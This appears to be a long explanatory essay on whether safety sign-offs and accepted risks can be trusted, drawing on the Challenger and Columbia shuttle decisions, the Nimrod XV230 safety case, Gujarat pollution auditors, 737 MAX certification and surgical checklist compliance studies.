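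In December, Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, gave 17 reasons for closing the problem, including tests the company had not yet carried out. On 10 December Thiokol's project director, Allan McDonald, sent the closure request to Marshall with a copy of the company's plan for better seals, and noted that the problem would not be fully resolved for some time. Russell testified that people at Marshall had asked for items open for six months or more to be closed. When asked why anyone would close a problem while still working out how to fix it, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." He had not realised that the item carried a formal launch constraint.

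On 18 December, Marshall staff recorded that they had received the contractor's closure. On 23 January 1986, five days before the accident, they entered "problem is considered closed" on the reports for both the nozzle joint and the field joint. They cited Thiokol's improvement plan and letter, although no new seal had flown.

At a Rogers Commission hearing on 2 May 1986, Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor project, testified that these entries were mistakes. Mulloy said they had rejected Thiokol's request, but the staff who ran the tracking system had entered the closure while the letter was still under review. Both men said that the constraint was still in force and that Mulloy had waived it for Challenger's last flight. A printout from February 1986 partly supports their account, because it still listed the nozzle report as open. But the commission found no record of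 such a waiver, or even of an explicit constraint.

Mulloy also said that quality staff normally flagged every open problem at a readiness review, but did not flag this one because their system mistakenly listed it as closed. The final review took place on 15 January. If Mulloy was right, the 18 December entry must have caused the omission, because the better-known entry was made eight days after the review.

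If someone had flagged the constraint in January, Mulloy would probably have waived it for a seventh time. The clerical error therefore mattered less than the fact that the constraint had never been visible above Marshall. The Rogers Commission found that Jesse Moore (head of spaceflight at NASA headquarters), Arnold Aldrich (manager of the shuttle programme) and the launch director did not know about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. No O-ring problem appeared in the several inches of paper from the readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight.

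Thiokol and Marshall had briefed headquarters on the erosion in August 1985. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight, but Thiokol and Marshall had also advised that it was safe to keep flying. An official who remembered that briefing and then saw a readiness certificate with no mention of O-rings could reasonably have assumed that Marshall had dealt with the problem.

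### Foam from the external tank

The shuttle's external fuel tank was covered in insulating foam. NASA's design requirements did not allow foam to break off and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, but pieces still broke off. The largest came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the orbiter was attached to the tank. On 16 January 2003, foam from this ramp struck the orbiter Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed it on its return to Earth.

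NASA usually opened an "in-flight anomaly" after such an event. Before the next launch, a named part of NASA had to resolve the problem or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces what happened to these anomalies over 20 years. Five of the cases were handled in quite different ways.

| Flight | Launch date | Foam loss or damage | How NASA dealt with it |
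|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | A 19-by-12-inch piece missing from the left ramp | Closed after repairs to the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | Five holes in the tank's foam, the largest reaching into the ramp | Closed after engineers made vent holes to release trapped gas, which they thought was the cause |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece missing, and the largest area of tile damage in shuttle history | Closed by one office as an accepted risk and by another as not a safety issue |
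| STS-87 | November 1997 | 308 marks on the orbiter, probably from foam on another part of the tank | Closed after STS-101, once foam loss had fallen to an "acceptable level" |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | A 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece missing from the left ramp | No anomaly opened; managers assigned an "action" instead |

Shuttle flight numbers don't follow the order of launch. STS-46 flew after STS-50, and STS-113 flew before STS-107, Columbia's last mission.

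The first closure addressed the damage but not its cause. The second addressed a supposed cause, but the board's experiments later suggested that other mechanisms might be involved. After STS-87, engineers sanded and vented the foam over several flights, but the board judged that this only returned foam loss to its earlier level. All three closures followed real work, and someone reading them one at a time would have had little reason to object, but the series as a whole was more worrying because the foam kept coming off.

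The two closures after STS-50 contradicted each other. Two days before STS-46 launched, the office responsible for how the shuttle's parts worked together used Integration Hazard Report 37 to close its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk", which acknowledged that the foam posed a risk. The external tank project office closed a separate anomaly on the grounds that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue".

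In October 2002 NASA's photographic analysts recommended opening an anomaly for the foam loss on STS-112. A board of managers instead assigned the tank project an action to find the cause, due on 5 December, after STS-113's scheduled launch on 10 November. The due date later slipped until after STS-107. This was the first known loss of ramp foam that NASA had noticed but not treated as an anomaly. Programme rules required the next readiness review to discuss open anomalies but not open actions, and the review documents for STS-107 did not mention the foam.

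Managers discussed the foam loss before STS-113, at a readiness review on 31 October 2002. In its slides, the tank project wrongly described the ramp's design as unchanged and noted that experienced staff had applied the foam. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same area. The managers agreed to call foam loss an accepted risk and signed the certificate of flight readiness.

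The 99% came from a count over 61 flights that began after the loss on STS-50, so it left out three of the four ramp losses NASA then knew about. It also treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen the right one do so. (One loss among the 122 ramps on those flights is 0.8%, which would account for the figure.) After the accident, the board counted seven losses from the left ramp in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. The seven include the accident itself and two losses found only when the board made NASA search its old images, so this estimate depends partly on hindsight. But the four losses known before the accident would still have given a rate of nearly 6% over the other 71 flights.

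Over two flights, a 1% chance of ramp loss per flight gives about a 2% chance of at least one loss, and a 10% chance per flight gives 19%. That difference mattered to someone deciding whether to wait for the tank project's analysis. These are not the probabilities of losing an orbiter, since most pieces of foam did no serious harm.

### How a defect comes to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger decision, named this pattern the "normalisation of deviance" in a 1996 book. People inside an organisation come to accept as normal something that breaks their own standards and would alarm an outsider. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that NASA had an institutionalised process for normalising signals of danger. The process works in small steps. Something unexpected happens, people study it and decide they can tolerate it, and the next flight returns safely. They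 then compare the next surprise with the last one instead of with the original design.

Engineers moved the O-ring limits in this way. At first they expected no erosion. Then they observed 0.053 inches on the second shuttle flight, calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches, and were reassured by a test at 0.095 inches, about 5% above that maximum. When 0.171 inches of a ring eroded in 1985, they attributed it to the weak leak test and flew again. A member of the Rogers Commission suggested to Mulloy that the limit for flying had risen along with the damage, and Mulloy agreed.

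Vaughan told Astronomy magazine that NASA's staff followed every prescribed procedure and checked every box while failure became routine. This makes the problem hard to detect from the record. The paperwork for a normalised defect can be complete, with sincere signatures and a long list of earlier approvals, whereas a dishonest closure may leave a gap.

Engineers have to learn from experience, and they would never finish a test programme if they stopped at every surprise. A safe flight is some evidence of safety, but it is weaker evidence than it feels. If the boosters had a 5% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the shuttle programme would still have had a 29% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last one. The slides for STS-113 cited 112 flights without dangerous foam damage, but a 1% risk per flight would have produced such a run about a third of the time.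 Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared relying on past successful flights to playing Russian roulette.

A better test is whether people accepted the defect because they understood it or because it had not yet caused a disaster. If they understand a defect, they can make predictions that may prove wrong, as the one about 0.090 inches did. NASA should have withdrawn its acceptance when a ring lost 0.171 inches, and its decision to keep flying after that is easier to criticise than its earlier tolerance of some erosion.

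Vaughan's explanation also competes with a simpler one, that managers knew the danger and gave in to the schedule. AHRQ PSNet (2005), a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, summarises the book as adding two causes to schedule pressure: knowledge scattered among groups that didn't share it, and a habit of explaining away unwelcome results. The Columbia board found both normalisation and pressure. Delaying STS-113 beyond early December 2002 would have kept a space station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and disrupted the planned date of a major station launch. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, because a manager under pressure has more to gain when everyone already regards a problem as normal.

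### When accepting a risk is legitimate

An organisation that banned accepting risks would have to stop operating, since no chemical plant or rocket is free of hazards. Removing one hazard can also create another, as the stronger leak test did. And a ban would tempt people to record accepted hazards as fixed, which would leave readers knowing less than before. The shuttle and Geismar records suggest four conditions an acceptance must meet before a reader can rely on it.

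Accepting a risk first requires a stated reason that is specific enough to be proved wrong. At the time of the Columbia accident, NASA defined an accepted risk as a threat that was known and understood, could not be completely eliminated, and arose from circumstances unlikely to recur. Foam loss met the second condition at best. Managers could have based a better reason on a 1990 estimate by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback, who calculated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter on about one mission in 1,000 and attributed about 40% of that risk to debris. The estimate was uncertain, but managers could have compared it with new damage and changed their minds. *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of the Columbia board's report, found that safety staff often accepted critical risks "without qualitative or quantitative support".

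Whoever accepts a risk also needs authority over everything the hazard could damage. The tank project closed its foam anomalies as no threat to safety, but the foam hit the orbiter, which belonged to a different project. Mulloy had full responsibility for the boosters, but a booster failure would destroy the whole shuttle. In both cases, the people who accepted the risk were responsible only for the part that caused the damage.

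An expiry date can stop people from relying on a judgement after the reasons for it no longer hold. Managers in 2002 were still relying on Hazard Report 37, from 1992, because NASA had no process for updating a hazard analysis after an anomaly. But a date alone is weak protection. Each O-ring waiver covered only one flight, and Mulloy renewed them six times. The action on STS-112 had a due date, but it fell after the next planned launch and was later moved past another launch. An expiry date works only if operations stop when it arrives, unless someone makes a new case that takes account of what has happened since the original judgement.

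Finally, whoever signs last must be able to see that a risk has been accepted. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had no system to make every level of management consider launch constraints and their waivers. Projects also had to report every flight anomaly to Aldrich's office, which might have alerted senior managers. But Aldrich testified that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so his office received no such reports. One line on the readiness certificate stating that Mulloy had waived a launch constraint on the booster seals six times would have given Moore and Aldrich a reason to ask why.

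Managers can accept a risk for bad reasons even when the hazard is openly discussed, though. At the review for STS-113, the foam was on the slides, and NASA's head of safety questioned both Hazard Report 37 and the tank project's argument. The managers still accepted the risk, relying on a faulty count and a false statement about the design.

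## Whether the person who signs is free to refuse

A signature is evidence of safety only if the signer might have withheld it. Suppose a plant is thought 80% likely to be safe before an engineer reviews it, and the engineer always signs for safe plants and notices serious problems at nine in ten unsafe ones. If the engineer refuses to sign whenever they notice a serious problem, an unsafe plant gets the signature 10% of the time, and a signature raises confidence that the plant is safe to 98%. If an equally skilled engineer dares to refuse only one time in three after noticing a problem, an unsafe plant gets the signature 70% of the time, and a signature raises confidence only to 85%.

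### Four parts of independence

A reviewer's freedom to refuse depends on who pays them, who appoints and promotes them, what they can see, and whether their refusal stops the work. People often call a reviewer independent based on only one of these factors, usually that the reviewer works for another company.

The owner of the invented chemical plant could hire an outside consultant to lead the review before restart. The consultant would have no bonus riding on the restart date, but would know that a critical report might lose them the next contract. Paying the consultant from a separate fund would not help much if the plant manager still chose who got the job, because the manager could pick someone known to be lenient. Similarly, an employed inspector on a fixed salary would not be paid less for refusing to sign, but may put their promotion or career at risk if the plant manager writes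 their appraisals.

Even a reviewer whom nobody can punish for refusing can judge only the information they have. The senior managers who could have stopped Challenger's last launch did not know about Mulloy's waivers.

If a plant manager can restart the plant despite the reviewers' recorded objection, their refusal is only advice. Some organisations give reviewers a veto. In the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for submarines, for example, project managers cannot overrule the technical authorities. But reviewers with a veto may stop work over something trivial if a delay would not affect them.

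A reviewer's independence is different from their competence, which is the ability to notice that something is wrong. In a hypothetical plant, one valve can cut a pressure vessel off from its relief valve. An accountant with no ties to the plant would probably miss the problem. The engineer who drew that valve into the design might see the danger within a minute of being asked about it, but would then have to report their own mistake to a manager who wants to restart the plant.

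A reviewer's detection power is the share of serious problems they both notice and record. An engineer who notices 90% of serious problems and records half of those has a detection power of 0.45, the same as an outsider who notices 45% and records them all. Freeing the engineer to record every problem they notice would double their detection power, but more independence would not improve the outsider's.

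### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air. The fire was in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes. Much of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concerns a safety case that people signed without reading properly.

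The danger came from hot pipes running close to places where fuel could escape. The manufacturers created it in stages, by fitting a hot-air duct in about 1969, adding a connected cooling system in about 1979, and making mid-air refuelling permanent in about 1989.

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) managed the contract and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

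Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. Yet fewer than half of those years came after the permanent refuelling modification, and the aircraft were getting older and being used more.

BAE's analysis left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot duct, was in both groups. It probably destroyed XV230, and BAE had not properly assessed it. For many of the open hazards, the company recommended only vaguely that somebody should do further work.

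At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task. The Review found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

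The project team and QinetiQ could have found the gap by reading BAE's reports, but the project team did not read them carefully and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. QinetiQ had also sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and had never clarified its own role. Afterwards the project team rated the outstanding risks itself and wrongly classed H73 as "tolerable".

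In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which gave another chance to catch the mistake. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, nobody considered what the rupture meant for the safety case.

At Geismar, somebody had marked an unfinished action "complete", so later readers had little reason to look at it again. When the project team and QinetiQ signed off BAE's work on the Nimrod, hazard H73 was still open in BAE's own reports, along with two-fifths of the other hazards. Anyone who relied on the signatures without asking for the reports could not see this. If the sign-off had also given the number of open hazards, it would have been very hard to believe that the job was finished.

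### Why nobody refused

QinetiQ was a separate company that was not responsible for the design, and it could have read BAE's reports. It depended on the project team as its customer, but Haddon-Cave's main complaint was that its staff did not check the work or ask intelligent questions. He called the company's approach "lax and compliant". Independence gave QinetiQ's staff a chance to object, but they knew too little about the safety case to do so. It is also unclear whether an objection would have stopped the sign-off, because QinetiQ's role was so vague.

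The project team, led by Group Captain George Baber, could have sent BAE's work back, but doing so would have taken time and probably money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes the pressures on the team. The MOD's logistics organisation had a target to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, and the Nimrod team also had to support operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. A former senior RAF officer told the Review that by 2004 people had to be on top of their budgets if they wanted to get ahead.

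The MOD had also weakened the checks on Baber's team. It had abolished the post of chief engineer of the RAF, ended full airworthiness audits, and removed a level of senior officers from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. Baber said he felt "abandoned" when that level was removed. The chapter treats these pressures as a partial explanation for his failures but not an excuse. Army Technology reported that Baber acknowledged at the inquest that mistakes had been made in the hazard assessment.

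### Replies to the Review

BAE accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its internal processes and apologised unreservedly (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*). This admission is narrower than Haddon-Cave's finding that the company had deliberately kept information from its customer. BAE also said that the cause of the accident would never be finally determined, while QinetiQ said it would study the report before responding in detail and would seek to learn from it (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*).

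BAE was right that some uncertainty remained. Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Haddon-Cave was certain that the hot duct had ignited the fuel, but he could say only that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and he rejected the coroner's different explanation. The safety case was still inadequate, because fuel could reach a hot duct whether or not that was exactly how XV230 caught fire, and BAE had not properly assessed the danger.

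Other critics thought the Review blamed the wrong period. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a campaigning web page, traces the decline in airworthiness to a 1987 RAF supply policy and accuses Haddon-Cave of ignoring evidence of this when he dated the failures to 1998. It also partly defends Baber, arguing that he should have inherited an up-to-date safety case and did more than his predecessors by commissioning one. The page is one-sided, but part of its argument is plausible. A July 1998 airworthiness report that Haddon-Cave quotes already described low staffing and declining experience, so some of the trouble must have started earlier. Aerossurance also thought the Review did not adequately justify one of its comparisons with the Columbia accident, about the effect of imposing "business" principles.

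If the decline began in 1987, the officials Haddon-Cave singled out over the cuts after 1998 deserve less of the blame. That date makes little difference to the judgement on the sign-off, because reading the reports would have revealed the open hazards in any year.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on how much a reviewer's position affects what they report, which a single accident can't show. The researchers changed the position of some auditors who measured industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, left others as they were, and checked the accuracy of both groups' reports.

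From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reporting, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

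The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, followed new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' fees depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

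Towards the end of the second year, the colleges made unannounced repeat measurements at plants under both sets of rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants under the old rules exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine particles from boiler chimneys. The colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of these plants as just below the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. A reading just below the limit was presumably less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

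The table covers all the pollutants in this comparison. Its first two rows come from estimates by Duflo and colleagues. The other rows follow from those two, assuming that auditors sometimes passed a reading that should have failed but never failed one that should have passed. These derived figures are rough because emissions vary from day to day.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, by repeat measurement | 55.7% | 61.5% |
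| Readings within the limit, by auditors' reports | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Chance that a reading over the limit was reported as within it | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a report that a reading was within the limit | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Share of such reports that were true | 66% | 92% |

Under the new rules, the gap between the auditors' reports and the repeat measurements fell from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4, or by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when working under the new ones. The improvement was therefore not simply a result of better auditors moving to the plants under the new rules.

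About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could easily have been due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which makes the effect on air sound more certain than it was.

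The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits how the regulator used its powers. Closure warnings and orders to disconnect utilities such as electricity made up under 10% of its responses when plants exceeded a limit by less than half, but over 70% when they exceeded it more than tenfold. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour where the plants expected the regulator to act on them.

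The experiment could not separate the effects of the four changes because the plants under the new rules got all four. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, since unchecked auditors could have kept the extra money or passed it back to the plants. In January 2015 Gujarat's regulator revised its audit scheme and cited the experiment, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

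### How far the result applies to safety

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, although they believe every market for outside audits has the same basic conflict of interest. Their result under the old rules transfers best to safety. Gujarat had certificates, limits on repeat work and penalties for false reports, yet auditors still passed about two-thirds of the readings that should have failed. Similar rules are therefore not enough to show that a safety reviewer is independent.

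The reform's success is harder to repeat in other fields. Measuring smoke and waste water is routine, so the auditors mainly needed a reason to do the work and report the result. But paying the inspectors of the Boeing 787's battery cells from a central fund would not have made their scans any clearer.

The repeat measurements also gave the researchers a reliable answer within weeks. A company could check simple findings in the same way, by sending a second team to retest a random sample of repaired alarms. It couldn't check an estimate of the probability that an aircraft will catch fire this way, because a bad estimate may go unnoticed for 30 years.

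Finding reviewers would be harder too. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat study, but very few organisations could have assessed a Nimrod's fuel system without months of preparation. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. That would be practical for safety reviews, but would also give the reviewer and client more time to become friends.

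### The case for insiders

In his review of the Nimrod, Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD stop outsourcing safety cases and bring them in-house. He complained that outside consultants often had little practical knowledge of an aircraft and might never have seen one of its type. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

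Haddon-Cave found support in the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A senior railway inspector told the inquiry that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective", and executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. Air crews also have a strong reason to be honest about danger, because they will be on board. Insiders can often fix a problem as soon as they find it, as the engineer did with the relays at the invented plant.

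This is a good reason to ask insiders to search for hazards, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether the search has succeeded. "Insider" can mean a crew member who will fly in the aircraft or a manager who has to deliver it on budget. Baber's team was inside the MOD, and BAE probably knew the Nimrod's design better than anyone, but neither dealt properly with H73. Insiders are also likely to share beliefs, such as that the aircraft is "safe anyway", so adding more insiders may add little evidence.

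Haddon-Cave proposed that the people who operated and maintained an aircraft would play a major role in writing its safety case, but the regulator would own it. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of assuming safety. The MOD set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010.

### Boeing employees working for the regulator

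The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, as it did for the Boeing 737 MAX. These employees know the aircraft and can raise a problem while there is still time to change the design. But the manufacturer pays and promotes them, and refusing to sign on the FAA's behalf may hurt the company.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed less than five months later, killing all 157. In both accidents, a flight-control system called MCAS acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published its conclusions in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

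The House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX identified "conflicted representation" as one of five main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). This meant that Boeing employees were assessing their own employer's aircraft on behalf of the FAA. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

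The US House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes blamed them on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The engineers made those assumptions despite knowing the aircraft well, and management's lack of openness would have made it harder for outsiders to correct them. The FAA's experts did not depend on Boeing for pay or promotion, but their own agency could still overrule them if they refused to sign off.

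This evidence has limits. The committee's Democratic majority staff prepared the report, and Congress investigated the 737 MAX because it had crashed. The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers' employees for decades, and most of the resulting airliners have flown safely. The 737 MAX case alone can't show whether government staff would have missed fewer hazards, and government staff did miss the error in Boeing's analysis of the 787 battery.

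The 737 MAX case gives reason not to rely on insiders' approval in safety reviews unless someone outside the company can see the same evidence and stop the work. It gives little reason to exclude insiders from the reviews.

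## Whether clean records go with fewer accidents

Investigators studied the sign-offs for the Nimrod, the space shuttles and the 737 MAX only because aircraft and spacecraft were lost. To learn whether clean records usually go with safety, researchers need data from many sites and a measure of safety that is independent of the people who keep the records. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, which repeat similar procedures thousands of times a year and record patient deaths.

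### Checklists marked complete

A surgical safety checklist is a small sign-off that an operating team makes several times a day. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, divided between the time before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The team is supposed to go through each item aloud, and someone then notes in the patient's file that it did.

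Levy, Senter, Hawkins and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, compared checklist records with what staff did at a children's hospital. Observers watched 142 operations, and the hospital's files showed the pre-incision phase as complete for every one. In most cases the staff had carried out only four of its 13 items, according to *Paper: Surgical Safety Checklist* (2012), a blog post about the study. Since careful and careless teams had the same "complete" record, its likelihood ratio was 1 and it gave no evidence of a team's care. The study covered only one hospital, and Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

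Other researchers have found the same gap elsewhere. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports on 854 operations observed at ten hospitals. The observers already worked in the operating rooms, so that surgeons would not behave better than usual because they noticed they were being watched. The paper also summarises a British study by Pickering and others, who watched 294 operations at five hospitals. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compares patients' electronic records with video of 45 gynaecological operations from 2021.

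| Setting | What the records or hospitals reported | What observers or cameras found |
|---|---|---|
| US children's hospital | Pre-incision phase complete in 100% of operations | Usually 4 of 13 items carried out |
| Five British hospitals | Checklist used in 95% of operations | All the information communicated in 55% |
| Colorado | Over 90% of hospitals in a state survey used the checklist | 16% to 99% of teams carried out an item, depending on the item |
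| One gynaecological operating room | 89% of items completed | 47% of items completed |

If staff in the video study completed 47 of every 100 items and recorded 89 as complete, they ticked at least 42 of the 53 items they skipped, or 79%. Even if they also ticked every item they completed, the likelihood ratio of a tick was at most about 1.3, meaning that a completed item was at most about 1.3 times as likely to be ticked as a skipped one. The cameras may have missed checks that staff made silently or in another room, in which case the records were somewhat more reliable than this rough estimate.

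Skipping an item isn't always dangerous. In Colorado, nearly every team confirmed that it had the right patient and procedure, but only 19% discussed expected blood loss and 16% the likely length of the operation. Biffl and colleagues point out that these may hardly matter in a routine hernia repair, and that people who work together every day don't need to introduce themselves. They had no data on how complex each operation was, so they couldn't check whether teams skipped items mainly when it was safe, and a record marked "complete" doesn't show whether an omission was sensible or careless.

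Some false records are probably sincere. Turley and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, discuss new research on a Belgian vascular surgery team that reported following the pre-incision checklist more closely than observers found it did. They suggest that clinicians can be mistaken about what they do, and that the checklist may have become a habit. Other false records are made knowingly. Several health professionals interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* mentioned checklists marked complete when the review was not. A warning about honesty won't help a team that thinks it is already doing the checks.

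ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised checklist adherence from 30% to 96% of operations in two years, partly by letting staff adapt the checklist and making clear who should lead it.

### Checklists and deaths

The gap between records and practice would matter less if hospitals with complete records still had fewer deaths. In a pilot at eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell by nearly 50% and complications by 36% after the checklist was introduced, according to Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist*. But Biffl and colleagues note that five of the eight hospitals had no significant improvement individually, and that death rates before the checklist were higher than is usual in the United States.

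A much larger test followed in Ontario, Canada, where a 2014 study by David Urbach and colleagues compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in a three-month period afterwards. Nearly all the hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Yet complications fell only from 3.86% to 3.82% and deaths from 0.71% to 0.65%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (2017), and chance could explain both changes. *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, by O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, found no improvement among children either. The odds of a complication were 1.01 times what they had been before, with a margin of error from 0.90 to 1.14.

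Urbach's result is consistent with a useful benefit in Ontario, but not with a halving of deaths. With that many operations, the margin of error on the change in the death rate is about 0.07 percentage points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a slight rise to a fall of 0.13 points, which would be 18% fewer deaths.

Researchers disagree about why Ontario did worse than the pilot. Urbach and colleagues suggested that teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks, which would fit what observers found elsewhere. Biffl and colleagues think it equally likely that the pilot's results were inflated, perhaps because staff worked more carefully while researchers were watching. Either way, Ontario reported near-perfect compliance without the large improvement that the pilot would have led readers to expect.

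Some later evidence is more favourable. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme to implement the checklist. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. Hospitals that volunteer for and complete such a programme may also be improving in other ways. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery*, a review of the wider literature, concludes that outcomes were better with checklists in most studies and no better in some.

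A Dutch study by van Klei and colleagues found that patients whose team had fully completed the checklist had less than half the odds of dying compared with patients treated before it was introduced. Patients whose team had only partly completed it did no better than those earlier patients. The link between complete records and survival may partly reflect how ill the patients were, because the teams completed fewer checklists in emergencies and for the sickest patients, who were more likely to die anyway.

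That difference alone can produce a large gap in death rates. Suppose that the checklist does nothing, that 10% of patients are very ill, and that 8% of the very ill die, compared with 0.5% of the rest. If teams complete the checklist for half of the other patients but only a fifth of the very ill, the death rate is 0.8% with a complete checklist and 1.6% without. Van Klei and colleagues adjusted for the differences between patients that they could measure, but hospital data rarely include everything a surgeon can see at the bedside.

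When almost every record is complete, it is hard to compare outcomes between complete and incomplete records. *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality* covers 5,145 operations, of which only 62 had incomplete checklists. If one patient in 20 died, researchers would expect only about three deaths among those 62. For 17 of the 62, the recorded reason was that the patient was unstable, so a higher death rate in this group might only reflect how sick the patients already were.

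### Accredited hospitals

Accreditation is a broader approval that covers a whole hospital. In a 2018 study, Miranda Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 US hospitals accredited by private organisations with 1,063 reviewed by state inspectors instead. They used records of more than four million patients aged 65 or over. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-reviewed hospitals, a difference that was not statistically significant by the study's own standard. After common operations, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients within 30 days (22.4% against 23.2%).

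The study is evidence against treating a private accreditor's approval as a sign that a hospital is much safer than one with only the state's approval. It doesn't show that inspecting hospitals is useless, because both groups had passed an inspection and differed mainly in who carried it out. There were no uninspected hospitals to compare them with, and hospitals that fail badly enough tend to improve or lose their funding.

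### What auditors ask for

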